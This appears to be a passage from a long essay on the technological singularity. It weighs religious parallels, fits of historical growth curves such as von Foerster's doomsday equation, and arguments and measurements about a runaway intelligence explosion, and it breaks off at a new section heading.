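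In 1998 two teams of astronomers reported that certain distant exploding stars were fainter than they would be if gravity were slowing the expansion of the universe. The expansion is speeding up. If this continues, the universe will never collapse, and Tipler's computers will not get the power they need from that collapse. Distant regions will also separate until no signal can pass between them, so no computer could gather information from the whole of space. Tipler replied that future life might cancel the acceleration by destroying ordinary matter on a vast scale, but nobody has shown that this would work. Astronomers do not know what causes the acceleration and cannot completely exclude a later collapse, but the present evidence is against one.

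Kurzweil's religious language does not depend on how the universe ends. In a later passage of *The Singularity Is Near*, he notes that monotheists describe God as having unlimited knowledge, intelligence, beauty, creativity and love. He says evolution produces more and more of these qualities, so it moves towards God but never arrives. This agrees with his growth curves, which never become infinite. His God is an ideal that evolution approaches, whereas Teilhard's Omega already exists and draws souls to itself.

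In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil refers to "whoever" designed the rules of the universe. Morgan (2025), in *The Singularity Is a Mirror*, takes this as an admission that a mind came before matter and information, and he thinks this refutes Kurzweil's theory. That is a lot to infer from one word, especially since Kurzweil himself put the word in quotation marks.

The historian Michael Bess makes a more serious objection in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*. He argues that Kurzweil, like Teilhard and the philosopher Hegel, pictures the cosmos as an acorn that grows into an oak. Nobody could confirm or refute that picture without standing outside history and seeing all of it. Bess adds that humanity has come close to nuclear war, which makes a guaranteed destiny hard to believe in. His objection applies to the claim that evolution has a goal, but not to Kurzweil's 2029 forecast for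 the Turing test, which anyone can check.

### Midgley and the escalator

In *Evolution as a Religion*, the philosopher Mary Midgley (1987) asked how belief in an evolutionary destiny had entered science. She studied predictions scientists had made in otherwise sober books. The molecular biologist William Day, for example, ended a book on the chemical origins of life by forecasting that humanity would split into several species. One of them, "Omega man", would have powers now associated with the supernatural. Day thought the major steps in evolution were coming at ever shorter intervals, so this species might replace us in fewer than 10,000 years. He concluded that "Man will make him", because ordinary evolution was too slow to produce Omega man in that time.

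Midgley traced such forecasts to the image of an escalator that carries life steadily upwards from matter to humans and beyond. The image came from the naturalist Jean-Baptiste de Lamarck and the philosopher Herbert Spencer. Darwin distrusted it and wrote that "no innate tendency to progressive development exists". In his theory, species branch like a bush, and some lineages become more complex while others stay the same or become simpler. Midgley concluded that prophets like Day were using the prestige of Darwin's theory for a claim it does not support.

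Midgley also found it odd that these writers presented the next stage of evolution as inevitable and then urged their readers to help bring it about. She compared this with Marxist writings and with the Gospel of Matthew, where people often do things so that a prophecy may come true. A duty to bring about an inevitable event makes little sense, because the event will happen whether or not anyone acts.

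Midgley did not use "myth" to mean a false story, and she did not think faith was always a fault. The railway pioneers George and Robert Stephenson, for example, needed backers who had faith in them. But the Stephensons were experienced engineers who tested their work at every step, and their backers could see what they were doing, whereas the people who promised supermen had no comparable work to show.

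Midgley tested the prophecies against the evolutionary theory they relied on, so her criticism is stronger than a list of resemblances to religion would be. But it applies only to forecasts that depend on evolution having a direction. Vinge based his predicted date mainly on improvements in computer hardware, so her criticism does not affect that part of his case.

### Farman's immortalists

Farman's book *On Not Dying* (2020) is about American "immortalists", who hope to defeat death by technical means. According to a library summary of the project, he examined three of their strategies: cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), research on ageing, and AI. He also looked at funeral homes, insurance companies and lawyers, all of whom help define when a life ends.

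Public Books' *Can Anthropology Look to the Future?*, a review of the book, explains that the three strategies are connected by the idea, held by many immortalists, that a person is fundamentally information. On this view, someone whose frozen brain still holds the right information is merely "deanimated", and a computer that held the same information would keep the person alive without a brain. Many immortalists also expect intelligence to spread through the cosmos, which gives their own lives a part in its purpose.

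Farman denies that this is religion in disguise. He holds that secular thought has its own tradition and problems, one of which is that materialists gave up the soul but never settled how the mind relates to the body. Immortalists try to settle this with the concept of information. In his 2022 survey, he objects that Geraci's approach leaves out what is new in transhumanism, including its technologies and the new kinds of self it encourages.

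Jean Langford, a fellow anthropologist, notes in *Biopolitics In Extremis* that Farman pays less attention to daily practice than to philosophy, and that his immortalists mostly stand for intellectual positions. His book is therefore better evidence of how their ideas fit together than of how ordinary members live by them. Langford also suspects that the idea of a self that can leave its body does, after all, come from religions whose gods stand apart from the world.

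The answer may vary from country to country. The anthropologist Anya Bernstein, whose work Public Books reviews alongside Farman's, traced Russian transhumanism to Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century librarian steeped in Orthodox Christianity. Fedorov wanted scientists to resurrect every past generation, which he called the "common task". Some of the Russians Bernstein studied still see themselves as continuing his work, and in their case the religious origin is documented.

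### A Catholic judgement

In 2025 the International Theological Commission, a Vatican advisory body, unanimously approved *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), a long text on the future of humanity that was published the following March. The text describes the transhumanist search for immortality as the expression of a presumption "that is both naive and arrogant". It distinguishes transhumanism from posthumanism, which it defines as the denial that there is any human form worth preserving and regards as a kind of escape.

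The Commission considers the wish to surpass ourselves part of human nature and does not condemn it. Christians too hope to share in the life of God, which theologians call divinisation. In Christian teaching, God gives this freely to people who love him, and they remain human, whereas transhumanists hope to make themselves into something else by technical means. The Commission calls the idea of a technological "evolutionary leap" a temptation, and asks whether the search for a superhuman state might lead to a "subhuman" one. Mares (2026) highlighted its warning that people who put total trust in technology risk replacing the living God with a "virtual God".

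Other believers see a natural fit between their religion and transhumanism. Farman's survey describes one such group, Mormon transhumanists studied by the anthropologist Jon Bialecki. Mormons believe that humans can become gods, and this group sees technology as a way of raising the dead. These judgements concern what people should hope for. The Commission's only remark on whether machines will equal human intelligence is that the goal is "still far off", and its moral argument does not depend on the date.

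### Whether the resemblance counts against the forecasts

Critics often treat the likeness to religion as a refutation. Geraci is usually more careful. His 2010 article discusses the influence of these beliefs without deciding whether they are accurate. But in his 2018 essay *Engineering Prophecies*, he writes that the connections "call into question" the arrival of transcendent machines, since no apocalyptic vision has yet come true.

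That record is a good reason to distrust prophets who rely on visions or calculations from scripture, but a much weaker reason to distrust forecasters who use other methods. It also could not include a correct prophecy of human extinction, however great the danger, because nobody would be left to write it down. Geraci grants that progress in computing is measurable and that this is "at least more promising" than a vision in the night. But he also argued that Moravec's future looked little closer than it had in the 1980s, and that godlike machines were a long way from the email replies that Kurzweil's team at Google was then automating. AI has advanced so far since 2018 that this part of his case no longer holds.

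Defenders of the singularity add that they offer mechanisms and dates. Dates alone do not distinguish them, since religious groups have often announced a year for the end of the world. A mechanism matters more because it allows people to check progress. Moravec predicted how fast the cost of computing would fall, and anyone can compare his figures with actual prices. The forecasts that most resemble religion are harder to check, because no current measurement can show whether the universe will wake up or whether a perfect simulation of a dead woman would be that woman.

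Another reply is that many people who take superintelligence seriously expect it to kill everyone. They promise no new world or new bodies, so their forecasts lack two of Geraci's three features. Some critics compare these forecasts to religion anyway. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, treats the fear that a superintelligence will destroy humanity as another apocalyptic story. Adam Becker, quoted by Religion News Service, says that those who foresee destruction "serve the same interests" as those who foresee salvation. But if hope and dread both make a forecast religious, then a warning about nuclear war is religious too, and the label no longer helps anyone decide which warnings to believe.

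Tipler's case shows that evidence has to settle whether a theory of the future is true, however religious the theory is. No modern theory of the future is more openly religious than his, yet astronomers found evidence against it by measuring the brightness of exploding stars. If they had found that the universe's expansion was slowing enough to reverse, his theory would be much stronger, even though it would have drawn on Teilhard just as much.

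Comparing texts can also establish where an idea came from, when combined with records of who read whom, and it helps explain why people who have given up religion still find the idea attractive. It can also show where an author has linked two claims without defending the link. In an apocalypse, the new world and the new body have to arrive together because the old body cannot live in the new world. Moravec and Kurzweil likewise expect machines to surpass us at about the time we learn to copy our minds into them. But these are separate engineering problems, and superhuman machines could arrive a century before anyone can copy a brain. In that case, people would still have their biological bodies when the machines arrived.

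## Historical data: whether change is accelerating towards a date

Forecasters who name a year for the singularity usually support it with a curve fitted to past data. Historical data can show which kind of curve has fitted so far, and whether earlier such forecasts came true. The most famous gave the date 13 November 2026, which has now passed.

### Exponential growth, hyperbolic growth and S-curves

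Exponential growth, d*x*/d*t* = *kx*, doubles a quantity *x* every 0.69/*k* years and never makes it infinite. If doubling *x* instead makes it grow four times as fast, then d*x*/d*t* = *kx*². Dividing both sides by *x*² shows that 1/*x* falls by *k* every year, so it reaches zero on some date *T*, when *x* becomes infinite. The solution, *x* = 1/(*k*(*T* − *t*)), is called hyperbolic growth. Each doubling takes half the remaining time. If *T* is a century away, the first doubling takes 50 years, the next 25 and the one after that 12.5. No population or economy can be infinite, so a hyperbolic formula must stop fitting before *T*, and it can't be used to predict what will happen instead.

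An S-curve, or logistic curve, has a ceiling *M* and follows d*x*/d*t* = *kx*(1 − *x*/*M*). While *x* is small compared with *M*, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exactly exponential. Growth is fastest when *x* reaches half the ceiling, and then slows.

When an S-curve has reached a fraction *p* of its ceiling, the exponential that matches its early growth is higher by *p*/(1 − *p*). At 1 per cent of the ceiling the gap is about 1 per cent, smaller than the error in most historical data. Data from that stage therefore cannot show whether growth will stop at a hundred times the present level or continue without limit. The gap is 11 per cent at a tenth of the ceiling and 100 per cent at half. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, who considers a gap of 15 per cent too large to miss, calculates in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that it appears at 13 per cent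 of the ceiling.

### The doomsday equation

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in *Science*. They had fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population spanning nearly two thousand years.

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, because its members compete for food and space. Von Foerster's team suggested that humans might be an exception. People can communicate and so cooperate, and a larger population may find better ways to keep its members alive. If growth per person rises in proportion to the number of people, then total growth rises with the square of that number, which is the hyperbolic equation. Their best fit was

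*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

where *N* is the population and *t* the year. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The article itself gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
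|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2023 | 46.9 | 8.1 |

For about thirty years, the formula's only error was to underestimate the population. Stuart Umpleby's website, which collects replies to the article, lists one from 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The mathematician Brad Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still above the formula's prediction in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. After that, the formula increasingly overestimated the population, and by 2023 it gave nearly six times the true figure.

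The growth rate had diverged from the formula much earlier. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, dates the change to the early 1970s. In 1970 the formula implied growth of 1.7 per cent a year, and the real rate was about 2 per cent. By 1980 the formula implied 2.1 per cent, while the real rate had dropped to about 1.8. Because the actual population started out larger than the formula's figure, the formula took most of two decades to overtake it, and population totals alone would not have revealed the change for most of that time.

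The fit failed because birth rates fell. Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that population growth peaked in the 1960s, just as the article appeared, and that the global birth rate is now roughly half its 1960 level. Larger populations kept producing better medicine and more food, but people used their new wealth and security to have smaller families. Cohen told Gibbs that the formula did not allow for that choice.

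Von Foerster did not expect the formula to hold until the end. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported that he did not really believe the population would become infinite. Rocha (2026) writes in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that von Foerster expected some social, biological or ecological control to keep numbers within bounds. The article calculated that a stable population would require cutting the birth rate by about half. The birth rate has since fallen by that much, but people are also living longer, so the population is still growing.

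The mathematics alone could not have predicted the slowdown. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the hyperbola from a more general equation, in which growth per person rises exponentially with population. The hyperbola is a good approximation only while the effect of population on growth is small, so it breaks down near the singular date. Under the general equation, however, population would grow even faster and reach infinity sooner. To predict a slowdown, a model must include something that slows growth, such as parents who want fewer children.

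In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), the physicist Victor Yakovenko fits the population again, using figures from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plots 1/*N* against time, because a hyperbola then becomes a straight line that reaches zero at the singular date. He finds that population growth was roughly exponential until about 3000 BCE, when it began to speed up. Around 1700 its speed quadrupled, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. From then until 2000, the points lie close to a line that would reach zero in 2030. After 2000 they bend away from it. On his reading, the hyperbola describes only three centuries, rather than the two thousand years that von Foerster's team had in mind.

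Yakovenko replaces the infinite value with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.82 billion in 2062. The United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s. His forecast would require deaths to exceed births by an average of 75 million a year for 32 years, yet only about 60 million people now die each year. Yakovenko's curve fits three centuries of data well, but only a catastrophe or an almost complete end to childbearing could produce the collapse it implies.

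### The milestones of evolution

Kurzweil's case for acceleration relies on a longer history. *The Singularity Is Near* plots major events, from the formation of the galaxy to the internet, and shows that the gaps between them get shorter. One version of the plot uses a list that Modis compiled. According to Korotayev, Modis drew on about a dozen sources, including popular science books, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, a museum's timeline of the universe and a private communication from the biochemist Paul Boyer. Kurzweil's version has 27 milestones, dated in years before roughly 2000. The first is the origin of the Milky Way, 10 billion years before, and the last combines the internet with the sequencing of the human genome, 5 years before.

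Most milestones combine several events under one date, so some events are misdated. The Cambrian explosion, when most of the main groups of animals appeared, is dated to 430 million years ago, along with the first trees and reptiles. The asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs is dated to 54.6 million years ago, about 11 million years too late.

Korotayev converted the gaps between milestones into rates, so that a gap of 100 years becomes a rate of one hundredth of a milestone per year. He found that the rate in year *t* closely follows 2.054/(2029 − *t*), a hyperbola that becomes infinite in 2029. The formula gives about one milestone per thousand years in the first century and one per hundred years in the early nineteenth. Korotayev shows that this hyperbola fits the data much better than the exponential curve Kurzweil describes. The milestone data therefore point to a specific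 date, which an exponential curve would not provide because it never becomes infinite.

The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a list of about twenty "biospheric revolutions", mostly from Russian sources, without knowing of Modis's work. Korotayev's fit to that list gave 1.886/(2027 − *t*). Korotayev had many complaints about the choice and dating of events on both lists, but the agreement between them persuaded him that they reflected a real pattern.

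Korotayev reads 2029 as a turning point around which change begins to slow down, rather than as the date of a burst of invention, and he thinks the slowing started some decades earlier. He argues by analogy with population, which followed a hyperbola pointing to nearly the same date, 2027, until its growth slowed well before then. He regards the two curves as aspects of one global process.

The physicists Alessandro Bellina, Giordano De Marzo and Vittorio Loreto think it is a mistake to equate the two curves. In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024), they point out that one hyperbola describes the number of people, while the other describes the *rate* at which milestones occur, so the number of milestones grows only logarithmically. One day before their singular dates, von Foerster's formula gives about 60 trillion people, while Korotayev's, whose date is 2029, gives only 19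 milestones since the year 2000.

Bellina and colleagues use a theory in which new things arise when people or nature combine existing ones. Their equations become infinite only if time is continuous, so that combinations can follow one another without delay. If each round of invention takes some minimum time, growth can still be explosive, but it stays finite at every date. The equations also leave out limits such as scarce resources, so Bellina and colleagues conclude that a singular date gives practically no information about when growth will slow. This objection applies equally to Korotayev's turning point and Kurzweil's leap.

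### Whether the acceleration is an effect of hindsight

The biologist P. Z. Myers objected that Kurzweil had chosen his events arbitrarily. Recent events are familiar and well recorded, so a compiler lists the telephone, the radio and the computer separately. Hundreds of millions of years of early life may get a single entry, because they left few traces and few readers know about them. A list made this way will appear to accelerate even if change was steady.

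A compiler's fading attention to the distant past could by itself produce a curve very like the one Korotayev found. Suppose attention fades in proportion to distance in time, so that each event on the list is *r* times as long ago as the next one. An event *x* years ago is then followed by another after *x*(1 − 1/*r*) years, and the rate of events is *r*/(*r* − 1) divided by *x*. This is a hyperbola that becomes infinite at the time of writing. If 27 milestones are spaced in this way between 10 billion and 5 years ago, *r* is about 2.3 and the rate is about 1.8/*x*. Korotayev's fit to the real list is 2.054/*x*, with *x* counted back from 2029.

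The writer Kevin Kelly illustrated this by redrawing Kurzweil's chart as if someone had made it at earlier dates. Each time, the surge appeared to be happening at the date of the chart. Kurzweil had tried to answer the charge that he chose events selectively by plotting fifteen lists from different sources, which showed the same trend, but modern people wrote all fifteen. The agreement between Modis and Panov has the same weakness, because they used different books but looked back from the same decade.

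This objection means that a list of milestones cannot measure the acceleration or give it a date. The acceleration may still be real, since bias in the list does not explain why stone tools changed very little for hundreds of thousands of years while phones change every year. Population estimates are better evidence because they count the same thing in every period, although the early ones are rough. They show that population growth sped up for thousands of years and has been slowing since the 1960s.

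Patent counts also do not depend on anyone's list of great events. Bellina and colleagues found that the number of US patents has grown exponentially since about 1900, with no sign of the singular date that hyperbolic growth would imply. Patent counts are a poor measure of important inventions, because a patent may protect a trivial idea, but they measure technical change more directly than population does.

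### Modis's S-curve

Modis, who had compiled the milestones, thinks they lie on an S-curve and that we have already reached its steepest part. He calculated that if change had kept accelerating exponentially, new milestones would have followed in about 2008, 2015 and 2018, and then ever more quickly. In his 2012 chapter he wrote that the exponential pattern implied more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century. A decade later he reported that no new milestones had appeared. On his S-curve, the next one falls around 2033 and another around 2078.

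The AI results of 2025 and 2026 are the obvious candidate for a milestone earlier than Modis forecast. AI systems have solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, and they do a growing share of scientific and programming work. It would be hard to leave these results off a list that counts the internet and the genome as a milestone. If they belong there, Modis's forecast was about seven or eight years too late. But one milestone would not be enough to fit the exponential either, which required at least three by 2018 and many more since. Korotayev's hyperbola implies about five between 2000 and the end of 2026.

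A determined reader could find five by adding smartphones, gene editing, reusable rockets and RNA vaccines. Modis could reply that none of these matches the invention of writing or agriculture. Neither side can win this argument, because nobody wrote down in advance what would qualify. The forecasts would become testable if a panel agreed on the criteria now and applied them in 2033.

Modis also argues, more generally, that every natural growth process eventually follows an S-curve, and that a process below about a tenth of its ceiling is too small to affect society much. In his examples, trends began to matter at 7 to 13 per cent of their ceilings. By the time a trend worries people, it should therefore have at most about a fourteenfold increase left.

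Later data do not fit some of those examples. One was the total amount of oil that the United States had ever produced, which looked exponential from 1859 to 1951 and then bent into an S-curve. Yearly production should keep falling after the midpoint of such a curve, but it passed its 1970 peak in 2018, after drillers learned to extract oil from shale. Modis also expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to rise by less than a factor of eight, when Intel's largest processors had about 3 billion. In 2024 Nvidia announced a graphics processor with 208 billion, on two pieces of silicon. It is a different kind of chip, but engineers were clearly able to add far more transistors than he expected.

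These failures support Kurzweil's claim that a new method can take over when an old one nears its limit. Modis answers that a series of small S-curves is part of a larger one, which must also level off. That is very likely true, since the Earth's matter and energy are finite. But nobody can tell from early data where the larger curve will level off, and it might be far above the level at which machines surpass people.

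### Tests in economic statistics

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus asked what the approach of a singularity would look like in economic data. He considered an economy in which computers become steadily cheaper and can do some of the work of people. Whether growth accelerates depends on how easily firms can replace workers with computers. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms raise their use of capital relative to labour when labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to capital. If the elasticity is above 1, machines can take over a growing share of production, and growth can accelerate without more workers. If it is below 1, the tasks that still need people limit overall growth, however cheap computing becomes.

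If the elasticity is above 1, the owners of capital should receive a rising share of income as machines get cheaper, and the economy should use more capital for each unit of output. Productivity and wages should grow faster and faster. Nordhaus also looked at consumer spending, since cheap computing cannot dominate an economy if people spend most of their money on other things.

Most of Nordhaus's tests gave evidence against an approaching singularity. Productivity growth, for example, had slowed. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital had both risen, as the hypothesis requires, but when he extended those trends, the singularity was still on the order of a century away.

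His data end before chatbots came into wide use, so they cannot show the newest systems' effect on the economy. The tests also detect change late, because a firm has to buy a system and reorganise its work before productivity rises, and statisticians publish the figures later still. A negative result is therefore good evidence that the acceleration had not yet reached the economy, but weaker evidence about AI research, where it might start.

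Korotayev reports that hyperbolic fits to world production gave a singularity date of about 2005, and that the political scientist Rein Taagepera had obtained the same year in 1976. Bellina and colleagues consider the date's closeness to the 2008 financial crisis a coincidence. World output kept growing after 2005 at an ordinary rate of a few per cent a year.

In *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, Naudé (2026) uses the "hard steps" model, in which intelligent life has to pass through several very unlikely stages. Assuming six steps, he dates the start of the Industrial Revolution to about 1700, close to where Yakovenko's population curve steepens. He argues that the economy then entered a growth spiral comparable to the development of cancer, and that this marked a final phase of human existence. The agreement on 1700 supports the idea that something changed around that time. However,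 Naudé does not repeat Nordhaus's test of whether growth is accelerating today, and his conclusion depends heavily on the comparison with cancer.

### Chaisson's energy series

The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson measures change without a list of milestones. He uses the energy flowing through a system each second, per gram of its mass, as a measure of complexity. His figures rise from galaxies to human society.

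| System | Energy flow (watts per kilogram) |
|---|---|
| Milky Way | 0.00005 |
| Sun | 0.0002 |
| Earth's surface and atmosphere | 0.0075 |
| Plants | 0.09 |
| Human body | 2 |
| Human brain | 15 |
| Modern society | 50 |

The Sun ranks below a plant because its enormous output is spread over a huge mass. Chaisson finds that newer systems generally have higher values and that the rise has become faster over time. But the individual steps have not become larger. The human body's value is 22 times that of plants, while society's is only about three times that of the brain.

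Energy flow is a doubtful measure of complexity. A one-kilogram electric kettle that draws 2,000 watts scores more than a hundred times as high as a human brain. Chaisson compares systems of the same general kind and looks for broad trends, so this example does not refute his history of the universe. But a machine's place in the series cannot show whether it is more intelligent than a person.

In *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities* (2012), Chaisson accepts that change is accelerating and that a technological singularity may be coming, but he sees no reason to think it will matter more than the earlier appearance of stars, life or minds. He describes evolution as undirected and unpredictable, so the singularity would be one transition among many and cannot be evolution's goal or end. His series does not show how the transition would affect people living through it. The asteroid impact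 66 million years ago was also one event among many in the history of life, but it killed every dinosaur except the ancestors of birds.

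## Runaway machine intelligence: the argument and the measurements

A curve can fit history well without explaining why machine intelligence would run away from ours. The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that people would fall far behind.

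Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often drop that condition. According to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, Good also thought that such a machine would probably appear before the end of the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but he expected the machine to consist of "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's leading AI systems are very large artificial neural networks.

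The word "unquestionably" is too strong. Good gives a reason to expect each machine to improve on its designer, but not to expect the improvements to be large. Even a long series of improvements might add up to little if each is smaller than the last.

### Chalmers's three premises

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument with three explicit premises, so that critics could see exactly what they would have to deny. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

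1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each premise includes the condition that nothing, such as a nuclear war or a ban on research, stops intelligent systems from using their abilities. So a successful ban would prevent the explosion without refuting the argument. Chalmers judges intelligence by behaviour alone, so his conclusion doesn't require machines to be conscious.

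Chalmers supports the first premise partly with an argument from evolution. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. He admits that evolution might have needed enormous luck. This is a bigger problem than he allows, because only intelligent beings can ask how they arose. They will always find that evolution succeeded on their own planet, even if it failed on a trillion others. Our existence shows that a physical process can produce intelligence, but it is poor evidence that doing so is easy.

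The first premise depends much less on that argument than it did in 2010. At the time, Chalmers thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. AI systems now outperform skilled people on many long technical tasks but are still worse at some others.

Chalmers's second premise depends on whether people can easily improve the method that produces AI. Ordinary human reproduction is not such a method, because doing it better does not produce cleverer babies. Copying a brain in software has a similar limit, because a perfect copy is only as clever as the original. With machine learning, engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. The systems of 2026 came from machine learning, which makes this premise fairly safe.

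### The premise that carries the weight

The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In his example of how it might fail, a 10 per cent gain in one generation yields only 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on.

Suppose the first designer scores 100 on some scale of intelligence and builds a machine that scores 110. The table compares Chalmers's example with two alternatives.

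| Generation | Each percentage gain is half the last | Each equals the last | Each is 1.2 times the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 116 | 121 | 123 |
| 3 | 118 | 133 | 141 |
| 5 | 121 | 161 | 200 |
| 10 | 121 | 259 | 953 |
| 20 | 121 | 673 | 8.6 million |

If each gain is half the last, every machine is cleverer than its designer, as Good argued, but the score never passes 122 and there is no explosion. If each gain equals the last, growth is exponential, and if each is larger than the last, growth is faster than exponential. The threshold is a ratio of 1 between one gain and the next, as in Yudkowsky's version of the argument.

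The table counts generations, so it doesn't show how long the process would take. Chalmers separately describes a "speed explosion", in which designers run on the processors they design. This requires faster thinking but not better ideas. The growth is hyperbolic, so if the first doubling of speed takes two years, the speed becomes infinite after four. Chalmers accepts that physics would stop the process long before then.

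There is also no agreed scale of intelligence, and Chalmers concedes that the argument could succeed on one scale and fail on another. He therefore replaces intelligence with any ability that helps to increase itself, such as programming. An explosion in programming ability would then matter to the extent that other abilities rise with it. He thinks scientific ability is more likely to do so than happiness.

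### Felten on growth rates

The computer scientist Ed Felten objected to the argument in a series of posts for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. In the first, *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, he wrote that almost nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in a comment that human population and output had done so over the long run. The population figures show that Christiano was right about the past.

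Felten's next post for CITP contains a better objection. Exponential growth need not be explosive, since a savings account that pays 1 per cent interest also grows exponentially. And exponential growth in a machine's inputs may produce much slower growth in its performance. For more than thirty years, computing power and chess algorithms improved exponentially, while the standard rating of the best chess programs rose in a straight line. If designing machines is like playing chess, the rate of improvement might depend on the logarithm of intelligence. A rise in intelligence from 10 to 10,000 would then make progress only four times as fast, and growth would be barely faster than linear.

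Readers complained that the straight line depended on the choice of scale. In *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten agreed that anyone can turn a straight line into an exponential by changing the scale. He defended the usual chess rating by pointing out that officials had adopted it long before the debate about AI.

Even with that answer, the comparison still fails, because people designed each new chess program, and stronger programs did not make them better designers. The chess record shows diminishing returns from computing power, but not what happens when the product itself does the research. Felten says nobody can know for sure whether machine design resembles chess. He concludes only, and correctly, that Good's "unquestionably" lacks support.

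### Whether improvements get harder to find

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad makes the most sustained philosophical case against an intelligence explosion. He argues that the hypothesis rests on growth assumptions that its defenders, including Chalmers, have not adequately supported. One of his main reasons is that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that keeping the density of computer chips doubling at a steady pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

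Defenders can reply that machines might supply the extra effort, since a company can copy a program much faster than a country can train scientists. Whether this is enough depends on how much harder each doubling of AI capability makes the next one, and how much it raises research output. Suppose each doubling makes the next 50 per cent harder but also doubles the amount of research done in a month. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next takes 9 and the one after that under 7, and the whole series fits into four years. If each doubling raises research output by only 20 per cent, the intervals are 12, 15 and nearly 19 months, and progress slows. Thorstad's point about ideas is therefore compatible with an explosion, but he is right that defenders need evidence of how much each doubling would raise research output.

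Research also needs experiments. In *Thinkism*, Kevin Kelly rejects the assumption that greater intelligence would quickly solve every technical problem. A trial of an anti-ageing drug takes years, however clever its designer. This is a strong objection to forecasts of sudden progress in medicine, but a weaker one for AI research, where most experiments run on computers.

Those experiments still need computing power, which companies cannot copy like software. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which research labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. Progress then depends on the square root of each, so a hundred times as much labour with the same computers makes progress ten times as fast. This reverses the example above, because doubling the labour now raises research output by only 41 per cent, less than the 50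 per cent rise in difficulty, and each doubling takes slightly longer than the last. With more computers, each doubling could again be faster than the last, but factories and power stations take time to build.

### The length of tasks AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures progress by the length of the tasks AI can complete. It gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates each by how long skilled people take to do it. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

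At that rate the horizon grows tenfold each year and would reach a full year of human work, about 2,000 hours, before the end of 2028. But steady doubling is only exponential growth, and in an explosion the doubling time would keep shrinking. So far it has shrunk from the roughly seven months that METR first estimated, in 2025, for the preceding six years. Felten's warning about scales applies here too, because a task that takes twice as long is not necessarily twice as hard.

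The models do less well when a task calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI, a research group, likewise found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, which makes it easier to train models by rewarding success. Chalmers had this gap in mind when he asked which abilities would rise together. Designing better AI also calls for judgement, because choosing what to research is an important part of it.

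*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from such benchmarks with the tasks that AI completes inside companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the projected horizon is 33 times the one OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at METR's rate the horizon on real work would be only a year and a half behind the projection. But Naam also found that between June and October, OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly than the projected one. If that continues, the benchmarks will become a worse guide to how much research AI can do.

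### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

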